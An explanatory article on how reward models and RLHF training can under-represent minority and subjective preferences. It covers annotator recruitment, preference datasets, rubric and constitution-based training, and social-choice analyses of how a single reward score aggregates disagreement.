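# Social effects of reward models that under-represent subjective and minority preferences

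## What a reward model is and how it can leave people out

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a chatbot's answers. Developers use the scores in place of human judgement to train the language model behind the chatbot. They usually fit the reward model to records of which answers people preferred. A single score per answer can serve everyone reasonably well only when people agree on what makes an answer good. When they disagree, some people's preferences may have little effect on how the chatbot behaves.

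Suppose a user writes that her mother can no longer live alone, and asks whether she should leave her job and move home to look after her. Answer A describes how this would hurt her career and savings, and lists the kinds of paid care. Answer B starts from what a child owes a parent and explains how people make such a move work. Both answers are competent and factually correct, and well-informed people would disagree about which they prefer, with many on each side. The question is therefore a subjective prompt, meaning a prompt with more than one acceptable answer.

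Such prompts are common in the data that developers use. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) drew 25 pairs of answers from each of six preference datasets and had three annotators sort them. The sample is small, but by majority vote 106 of the 150 pairs, about seven in ten, belonged to prompts with several correct answers.

### From one comparison to a trained chatbot

A developer shows both answers to an annotator, a person paid or invited to judge answers, and asks which is better. The developer stores the prompt, the two answers and the choice, and many such records make up the preference data. Padmakumar and colleagues note that usually only one annotator judges each pair. A record can therefore show that this person preferred A to B, but not how many other people would have chosen B.

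Next the developer fits the reward model, a function r(x, y) that returns a number for a prompt x and an answer y. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The left side is the chance that an annotator prefers A to B, and σ is the logistic curve, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A 2-point gap gives about 88%, and a gap of about 4.6 gives 99%.

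Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the same as making this loss as small as possible, where y⁺ is the answer the annotator chose and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

If the reward model scores A one point above B, each recorded preference for A adds 0.31 to the loss and each preference for B adds 1.31, so preferences for B pull the gap down. If 100 annotators judge the two answers about the mother and 73 choose A, the loss is lowest when the gap is ln(73/27), or about 1 point.

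The gap can therefore capture how annotators split, but not why. A gap of 1 could mean that every annotator picks A 73% of the time, or that 73 out of 100 annotators would always choose A and the other 27 would always choose B. The standard method assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that conflicting choices are noisy readings of one shared truth, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies the mathematical theory of collective decisions to AI training.

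The last step trains the language model itself. Researchers call it the policy, π, because for each prompt it amounts to a probability distribution over possible answers. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards the high scorers. Developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_base:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

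The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and β is the weight of the penalty. (Halpern and colleagues write that weight as 1/β, so in their notation a larger β means a weaker penalty.) The whole procedure, from comparisons to trained policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The choice of β greatly affects how often the model gives B, the answer 27 people wanted. In the idealised case, where training can reach any distribution, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^{r/β}, where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. Suppose the starting model gives only A or B, each half the time, and A's reward is one point higher. With people's preferences unchanged, the trained policy gives A 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.25.

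### Three reasons why a score may not fit a person

Now take someone who would want B and keeps getting A. The explanation could be any of three, and each has its own remedy.

The annotator may have made a mistake. Perhaps she skimmed the answers or clicked the wrong button, and B was better by her own standards. More data helps in this case, because careless mistakes average out over many records if they don't favor a particular kind of answer.

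It may also be that nobody asked this person, or anyone like him. In that case the records are accurate about the people in them but contain nothing about anyone else. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise from the annotators in the sample to a broader population of users, as well as to prompts and answers that no annotator saw. Another hundred thousand records from the same pool would do little for him, though records from different people might help.

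People may also disagree even when the developer asks the right ones and they answer with care. More data then only makes the estimate of the 73-to-27 split between A and B more precise. Padmakumar and colleagues define the proper target of a reward model as this share, the fraction of users who prefer one answer to the other. That is a sensible target for an estimate, but a reward model could match this share perfectly and the person who wants B would still mostly get A, since A has the higher score for everybody. To serve that person as well, the developer has to let the score depend on who is asking, or change what the policy does with a contested score.

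All three cases are recorded in the preference data the same way, as "A over B". Developers need more evidence to tell them apart: the same annotator's choice a week later, answers from people outside the pool, and several judgements on each pair. A developer who skips this step and treats every conflict as an error will clean the data, and may well discard the records of people who reported their preferences correctly.

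A minority preference is one that fewer people hold than its rival on a given prompt. The people who hold it need not belong to a social minority, such as a religious or linguistic community, or have anything else in common. Suppose ten of the 100 people in the earlier example speak a minority language, and that four of those ten prefer B, as do 23 of the other 90. A chatbot that always gives A disappoints 40% of the minority-language speakers and 26% of the others. Yet 23 of the 27 people it disappoints belong to the language majority. An audit by language group would detect the difference in rates but overlook most of the people the chatbot disappoints.

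Reward models do not always fit disadvantaged groups worst. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) compared seven openly available reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The models most closely matched people from the American South with lower levels of formal education. They also matched people with incomes under $30,000 better than they matched certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Answering multiple-choice opinion questions is quite different from responding to a request for advice, but these results are enough to show that social status can't be used as a proxy for how poorly a reward model fits a group.

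### What training looks like in late 2026

RLHF as described above is the textbook version. Developers have since replaced parts of it, and some have dropped the fitted reward model altogether. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or coding, the program can supply the reward, and no one's taste affects it at that point. A program can't check advice about an ailing mother in this way. For prompts like that one, language models following written instructions have taken over a growing share of the judging from human annotators.

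AI feedback is one form of this. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed for its Claude models, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. Reinforcement learning then trains it further, using AI feedback based on those principles to pick the more harmless output. The model received no human data on harmlessness. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long explanatory document, also called a constitution. Claude uses it to generate training conversations and rank possible responses, and the results can be used to train later models. Anthropic has also experimented with training on synthetic documents, including fictional stories and direct descriptions of who Claude is, which needs no preference score. Anthropic still uses human comparisons too. The system card released with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 lists "preference selection" among the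 tasks of its crowd workers.

Rubrics are another form. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a language model, known as the judge, checks an answer against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents the method as a transparent alternative to opaque reward models. The output is still one number. In the version that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, each criterion k has a weight w_k, positive for a virtue and negative for a fault, and the judge returns g_k = 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not:

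$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

For example, suppose the question about the mother has three criteria: "lists options for paid care" with weight 4, "takes the duty to a parent seriously" with weight 2, and "invents facts about the family" with weight −2. Answer A meets only the criterion about paid care and scores (4 + 2)/8 = 0.75. Answer B meets only the criterion about duty and scores (2 + 2)/8 = 0.5. If the weights 4 and 2 were swapped, B would win by the same margin. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which camp's answer scores higher, and often a language model sets them. In *RankBuffer* (2026), one model uses each query and seven ranked responses to generate three to five criteria and give each a whole-number weight from 1 to 5. The criteria and weights stay fixed for the rest of training.

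*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a more complete break from reward models fitted to extensive human annotation. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced them with rubric-guided data and had the model in training also act as the judge, so that one round of training improves both its answers and its grading. DeepSeek reports better performance from "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". This could make representation better or worse. A small, varied group may represent users better than a large, narrow one. But the fewer people a developer asks, the more it matters who is left out, and the model relies on its own reasoning wherever their annotations give no guidance.

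The older kind of scorer is still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after its initial pretraining, uses a ready-made reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 to score open-ended quality, "where no deterministic verifier exists". Any slant in that scorer passes to the new model, even though its developers did not have to choose any annotators. At the largest companies, it is harder to tell how much of the judging people did. OpenAI, for example, says in broad terms that the training data for GPT-5.6 includes material from users, human trainers and researchers, which is too general for an outsider to work out the human share.

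All of these methods leave open whose judgement the score encodes. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document. Several Claude models contributed comments and draft text, and the acknowledgements name 17 outside commenters, including a bishop. That is a wider circle than many technical documents get, but it is not a sample of users. The text also needs interpreting. Claude is asked to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", but answers A and B could both pass that test, so a model that ranks them needs some other reason to prefer one. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that a constitution is itself a product of aggregation, at a higher level, and that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict.

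Rubrics often depend on annotators indirectly. Both *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) use pairwise preferences to train the model that generates the criteria, so a gap in the preference data can become a gap in the rubric. The judge also adds its own biases, and researchers have mostly not examined it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that earlier work consistently treats the judge as a fixed implementation detail, usually a single model.

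Written criteria are easier to challenge than a fitted reward model. A reader can see that a rubric doesn't mention family duty and object, but she can't find such an omission by reading the model's parameters. Her objection changes the score only if someone who controls the training acts on it.

Under-representation can therefore enter at any of several steps. A developer decides whom to ask, or who drafts the criteria, and how to record their answers. Fitting a reward model or grading against the criteria reduces those answers to a score, and training then optimizes the chatbot's policy for that score. When people with other preferences use the chatbot, some may be harmed by worse service, demeaning portrayals or a narrowing of public opinion.

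## Who is asked for preferences, and how their answers are recorded

A preference can disappear before anyone trains a reward model. Suppose a man would want answer B, which starts from what a child owes a parent. His view affects the chatbot only if the developer recruits people who share it, gives them a prompt that brings it out, offers them an answer like B, and keeps their choices when cleaning the data.

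### Recruiting annotators

HH-RLHF, the dataset Anthropic built to train a "helpful and harmless" assistant, is old but unusually well documented. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the recruitment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They recruited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and hired freelancers through Upwork. They also tried workers from other countries, but spot checks suggested lower quality, though they did not study this systematically. They then looked at their most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who accounted for about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well.

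That may screen out careless workers, but it also favours people with a certain kind of education, whose preferences may differ from other people's. Bai and colleagues did not drop workers for disagreeing with the researchers, which would have been the most direct way to lose dissenters. They also state that the scores predict what users will prefer if those users are "well-represented by our crowdworker distribution", and the whole method depends on that condition.

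OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they had to pass a screening test that partly measured their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. This sensitivity is useful in an annotator, but it only helps them guess what a devout Hindu or a retired miner would prefer.

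*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports that outsiders have little information about who annotates most reward datasets, beyond some documentation of open datasets, technical reports and general surveys of crowd work.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides data that can help show how much it matters who is asked. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. Two subsamples roughly match the UK and US populations on age, ethnicity and gender, and the researchers recruited the rest through 33 country-specific studies across world regions. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from AI, then held up to six conversations with language models. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider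 from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset holds 8,011 conversations and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The sample still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

Participants disagreed over the answers even when their prompts were nearly identical. In one cluster of such prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. The models' ranking also depended on who rated them. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven among those in Africa. Some of this movement is probably due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

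The researchers also ran an experiment in which random groups each chose their highest-rated model for everybody to use, then measured how well that choice suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a poor model. In the US sample, groups of 100 white participants chose models that suited the whole population better than those chosen by representative groups of the same size, but suited non-white people worse. An evaluation that reported only average satisfaction would have favoured the all-white groups.

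No panel could have picked a model that everyone preferred. When US participants saw the most popular model's answer alongside three others, they chose it 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The experiment used finished models, so it doesn't measure what a reward model fitted to each panel would have learned. It does show that a better sample improves the choice of a single model, but that most people still prefer something other than that model's answer.

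### Choosing prompts and candidate answers

Varied annotators don't help if the material contains nothing they would disagree about. In HH-RLHF, annotators wrote their own messages, so the topics followed the interests of a few dozen prolific people. Kirk and colleagues found that instructions change the topics a great deal. Participants asked to discuss something controversial wrote about abortion, gender identity and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, while those given a free choice asked about recipes, travel and popular culture. Participants' backgrounds also had some effect, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. A dataset of casual chats from one country will therefore contain few comparisons about another country's disputes.

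The candidate answers, which a language model usually writes, also limit which preferences annotators can express, though this limit is less visible. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular reply. If the model produces four secular replies, a religious annotator can only pick the best of them, and that choice is recorded as a vote for a secular answer.

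Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts. The answers they could choose from included a balanced one and two that leaned in opposite directions, either secular versus traditional or self-expression versus economic and physical security. The World Values Survey finds that people differ mainly along these two dimensions. In all five countries, preferences centred near "balanced" but spread widely in every direction. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned secular and self-expressive, a range that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

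Making the models' output more random did not reliably produce a wider range of values, since different words can express the same ones. Among sets of four answers to one prompt, on average only 15% included a traditional answer and 30% included one that stressed security. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", so that each answer made a similar one less likely to appear in the set. This method, which they call negatively correlated sampling, raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

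They also tested whether this changes what a model can learn. Using the opening prompts from PRISM, they had GPT-4o choose whichever candidate better fitted a target value, such as traditional values, and trained models on those choices. With ordinary candidates, including the original PRISM answers from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the target value better than the untrained version about as often as chance would predict. With the varied candidates, they did so around 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both labelled the data and graded the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who hold those values would be happier with the fine-tuned models. But it does isolate the effect of the candidates. A model can't learn a preference from the choices if no candidate expresses it, however many people the developer asks.

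The team then used the technique to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of human choices. Zhang and colleagues compare it with the other two as follows:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
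| Choices linked to individual annotators | no | yes | yes |

The prompts with ten or more annotators are especially useful because they show how people split on the same item. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in their own words. However, the sampling method only captures the views that the model generates as "diverse values", so any others are missing from the data.

### Instructions, and the 37% disagreement figure

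Annotators also need some explanation of what "better" means. Bai and colleagues mostly let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, hoping that data from a varied crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. This leaves room for real differences of opinion, but the records don't distinguish annotators who wanted different things from those who understood the question differently.

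In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with the 50% expected if they chose between two answers at random. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. So part of the disagreement came from combining two questions into one. But people also disagree about how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and splitting the question moves that decision from the annotators to whoever combines the two scores later.

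The 37% disagreement rate given for HH-RLHF comes from comparing Anthropic's researchers with crowdworkers on about 320 examples, so it doesn't show how often two crowdworkers would disagree with each other. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calls it a "cross-rater disagreement rate" and cites Bai and colleagues, who reported average agreement of about 63%. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the examples were a poor sample, since their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set. By comparison, InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

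Slocum and colleagues, citing Cai and colleagues (2024), add that researchers think much of the variation in HH-RLHF is random noise. Giving the majority's choice extra weight cleans up the data if the variation is noise, as they point out, but it removes minority preferences if people's tastes differ.

The 63% figure can't settle the matter. Suppose that everyone wanted the same answers and that researchers and workers made independent mistakes equally often, at a rate e. They would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong:

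$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.63 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 0.25$$

If mistakes alone made researchers and workers disagree on 37% of comparisons, each person would have to get about one comparison in four wrong. The agreement rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes and the two groups wanted different answers 37% of the time. In a middle case, a person finds the two answers about equally good and might choose differently on another day.

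In Bai and colleagues' paper, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. This hints at some noise in those choices. Pooling them evidently removed something that set individual workers apart from the researchers, which could have been mistakes or personal tastes that the majority didn't share. HH-RLHF has one annotator per prompt and doesn't link choices to individuals, so nobody can use it to check whether the same person would choose the same way twice, and any precise split of the 37% into noise and taste is a guess.

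### Turning judgements into labels

The developer then decides what to keep. In HH-RLHF, annotators could indicate how strongly they preferred an answer. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Someone who cared deeply about the duty to a parent therefore counted the same as someone who slightly preferred the list of paid care.

Hiring several annotators per item can make a minority preference harder to see. Suppose again that 73% of people prefer answer A and 27% prefer B. With one randomly chosen annotator per item, about 27% of the records on questions like this one will favour B, matching its share of the population. If three annotators judge each item and the developer stores only the majority's choice, B's share falls to 18%, and with five annotators to 13%. If the developer instead keeps only the items on which all three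 agree, 59% of the items are lost and B wins 5% of the rest. Kirk and colleagues note that collapsing judgements into majority votes is common. Doing so also changes which voting rule the reward model follows, as the next section explains. Storing every individual vote avoids the loss and needs no extra annotators.

Even a complete set of votes omits people's reasons and conditions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines these in what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote when Kirk and colleagues asked them to imagine instructing an AI how to behave. It therefore doesn't add a second sample. The answers averaged 40 words. One researcher coded all of them for the values they mentioned, using an adapted existing list, and a second independently coded 10%. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's κ of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance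 and 1 is perfect agreement.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value passed 23%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources or the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an issue, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. Participants also disagreed on other matters. Of the 229 who mentioned human-like behaviour, 131 wanted it, 76 rejected it and 22 had mixed feelings. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, 106 were in favour and 38 against. Many requests also came with conditions that a choice between two answers cannot record, such as that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked".

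Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture all this. The inference is reasonable, but they did not train a reward model to test it. The percentages reflect what came to mind in a short survey, and a person who didn't mention politeness may well want it.

They also checked 50 PRISM conversations. Twelve contained factual claims by the model, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. People who want the truth can still reward an error they haven't noticed, so a developer who relies only on their choices may train a model against what they asked for.

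### Asking the public about the rules

Some developers have asked members of the public about a model's written rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt, by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't balance the sample by race with the survey company's tools, and they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online tool where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant and incomprehensible statements, which left 275.

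To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and gave each statement s a "group-aware consensus" score. It multiplies together the estimated chance that a member of each group g agrees:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement that 85% of each group supported would score almost exactly that. One that 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group supported would score 0.38 and be excluded, even if most participants wanted it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that the process involves a kind of majority rule. This doesn't quite describe the formula, because either group can block a statement, but a rule that only the smaller group wants also fails. On contested questions, the constitution then contains no rule from either side, and the model's behavior depends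 on the rest of its training.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts, but the public's put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. The models did equally well in language and mathematics, and the public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a stereotype test. Although it was trained on the public's constitution, it matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give opinions.

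The 1,002 participants had limited influence. Both models used the same human feedback data on helpfulness, so the public had no say in that part of the training. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and they had no direct measure of whether it followed the principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution.

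OpenAI asked people to judge answers and worked back from their judgements to the rules its models should follow. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people for the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller exercise with about 1,000 participants across 19 countries, all able to read English and a third living in the US. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had selected because the ideal behaviour might be subjective. Three of the four answers covered a range of realistic opinions, much as in Community Alignment. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy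 theories.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals. After internal review, it adopted some, deferred others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also acknowledged weaknesses in the work. The ranking model had learned from human preference data, which could influence how it interpreted the Spec. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant. The work also focused on preferences that participants shared and left the disagreements among them for future research. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

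Both exercises gave the public more influence than the usual annotation job, since participants could object to a rule or propose a new one. But the goal of both was agreement, and the developer made the final decisions. Someone with a minority preference could express it in either process but had little chance of seeing it adopted.

### Cost, privacy and the people who do the work

Wider sampling can be affordable. PRISM paid its participants £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or roughly £16,000 for all 1,500, before platform fees and the researchers' time. Costs rise faster when many people judge each item. A budget for 200,000 judgements covers 200,000 items with one annotator each, or 20,000 with ten. Using ten annotators covers fewer topics but shows how people split on each item. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) observes that datasets of plural views that depend on human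 annotation are costly to expand and narrow in topic. A mixed design seems better value, with one judgement on most items and ten or more on those that pilot work shows to be subjective.

Testing whether a reward model fits a particular group requires some record of who chose what, which puts participants' privacy at risk. PRISM provides this record, unlike HH-RLHF, and its conversations cover religion, abortion and family relationships. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, checked the text for personal details and prohibited attempts to identify participants, but they acknowledge that risks remain. The risk is greatest for the people wider sampling is meant to include, because a member of a small religious community is easier to identify in a national sample than a member of a large one. Controlling access to the profiles would reduce this risk but slow outside checks.

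The work can also be unpleasant. Bai and colleagues asked some workers to provoke harmful answers, warned them that they might see upsetting content, and let them switch to the helpfulness task if they wished. PRISM's requests for controversial conversations carried a similar risk. Pay for Community Alignment's annotators ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of participation "thin" because the people whose feedback RLHF depends on don't usually share in the profits. Developers who recruit more widely for the sake of fairness should expect their recruits to ask about pay and working conditions.

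## How one reward score turns disagreement into a single answer

Even if a developer recruits a representative sample of people, shows them varied answers and keeps every vote, the reward model still has to give each answer a single score. How that score is fitted to the votes and how training then uses it determine which preferences the chatbot's answers reflect.

### Fitting a score amounts to counting votes

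Take one prompt and assume ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score at all. Let P(y ≻ z) be the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers answer y to answer z, and let D be the distribution from which the developer draws candidate answers. The Borda score of an answer is the average chance that an annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival:

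$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

The Borda score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, whose eighteenth-century voting rule ranks candidates in the same way. Under these ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof and trace its central identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

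The proof starts from the loss that the fit minimises. Raising r(y) slightly changes the average loss in proportion to the difference between two quantities: how often the model predicts that y will win, and how often y does win. At the best fit this difference is zero for every answer, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

When the candidates' scores are fixed, the left side depends on y only through r(y), and it increases with r(y) because σ is increasing. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and vice versa. The fitted model matches every answer's average win rate, but it can still mispredict individual match-ups.

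Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Counting how many people prefer each colour to each rival gives:

| | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
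| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red has the highest Borda score, although three of the five people put blue first. Solving the equation above for these votes puts red about 0.31 points above blue, and blue about 1.24 points above green. The fitted model therefore predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, but blue actually beats red 60% of the time. No three scores can reproduce all three match-ups, so the fit matches each color's average win rate and gets the red-blue result wrong.

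Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a failure because they think a chatbot should give the answer that a majority puts first. Red does have one advantage, though, since nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank blue last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable options over those with strong support from a narrower majority, and the classic complaint is that this rewards bland options over distinctive ones. On the question about the ageing mother, a noncommittal answer that few people dislike can outscore an answer that most people put first.

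With only two candidate answers, a reward model scores the majority's choice higher, because the Borda ranking and the majority ranking are then the same. With three or more, how it ranks any two answers also depends on the others, so it can disagree with the majority. If the developer removes green, blue beats red by three votes to two, although nobody's opinion of red or blue has changed.

### Majority labels, near-duplicates and shared parameters

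Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward model. The previous section described how this can lose minority preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that it also replaces the Borda rule with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue comes first.

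This serves the majority better in that example, but it discards how close each vote was, so a 51% win looks the same as a 95% win. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, fitting their individual votes gives a gap of about 1 point, as in the first section. After a majority vote, every label favours A. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap widens until some other feature of the training stops it. The 27 people who preferred B have no effect on the size of the gap either.

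Near-duplicate answers can also change the outcome. Suppose the colour example has four almost identical shades of red, and people choose between those shades at random. Each shade wins 2 votes against blue, 5 against green and an average of 2.5 against each of the other three shades, for a total of 14.5. Blue wins 3 votes against each of the four reds and 3 against green, for a total of 15, so it now has the highest score. Red was ahead only because of its unanimous win over green, and that win counts for less now that green is one candidate in six instead of one in three.

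Language models often write the same answer in many different words, so the data used to train a reward model can easily contain many near-copies of one answer. If a model produces ten secular replies to a grieving user and one religious reply, each reply's score depends mostly on how it compares with secular ones. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, under the standard way of fitting a reward model, adding a near-copy of one answer can substantially change the learned scores. They propose weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so that ten near-copies share roughly the weight of one answer. In a small case study on one prompt, with language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones.

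The developer has to choose how the weighted fit measures the similarity between two answers. A measure based on wording might treat a religious and a secular condolence as near-copies because most of their sentences match. The weighted fit also still uses the Borda rule. If the three colours take up equal shares of the space, the four reds together get the weight of one colour, and red wins again even though the majority prefers blue.

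Real reward models also can't set each answer's score independently. One set of parameters scores all answers to all prompts, so a change that improves one comparison may worsen another. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. In some cases, everyone prefers one answer to another, yet the best-fitting model ranks the less preferred answer higher. Later work extended the result to richer models. These results show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The Borda result therefore describes a fit under ideal conditions, and a real model can represent people's preferences less well.

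### What a choice leaves out

A vote for one answer over another doesn't record how much the voter cares. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, 80% of people get a benefit of 0.6 from answer A and 0.5 from answer B, while the other 20% get 0 from A and 1 from B. The average benefit is 0.48 from A and 0.60 from B. But if everyone reliably picks the answer they value more, A wins 80% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward score.

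People don't always choose so reliably. A common assumption is that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, where u is the value they place on an answer and κ is their choice sharpness:

$$P(\text{choose } A) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,(u(A) - u(B))\big)$$

In this example, A wins 47% of comparisons when κ is 1, 49.9% when κ is 5, 58% when κ is 10 and 79% when κ is 50. Some randomness in people's choices helps the minority. At low κ, the 80% who slightly prefer A choose almost at random, so their votes largely cancel out, while the 20% choose B much more consistently. As κ rises, choices become less random, and a slight preference comes to count as much as a strong one.

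At κ = 5, B is clearly better on average, but the votes are almost indistinguishable from those of a population in which everyone is indifferent. More comparisons of the same kind can't separate the two populations. Procaccia and colleagues proved more generally that for any method of turning comparisons into scores, some population of just two kinds of annotator has average rewards arbitrarily far from the method's output, even when the data represent the population perfectly.

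All of this assumes one person's 0.6 is comparable with another's. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* notes that maximising the average is better justified when the size of a person's utility is meaningful. Someone who rejects comparing utility between people can reasonably prefer a rule that only counts votes, and B's higher average would then not be a reason to choose it.

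### How much average benefit can be lost

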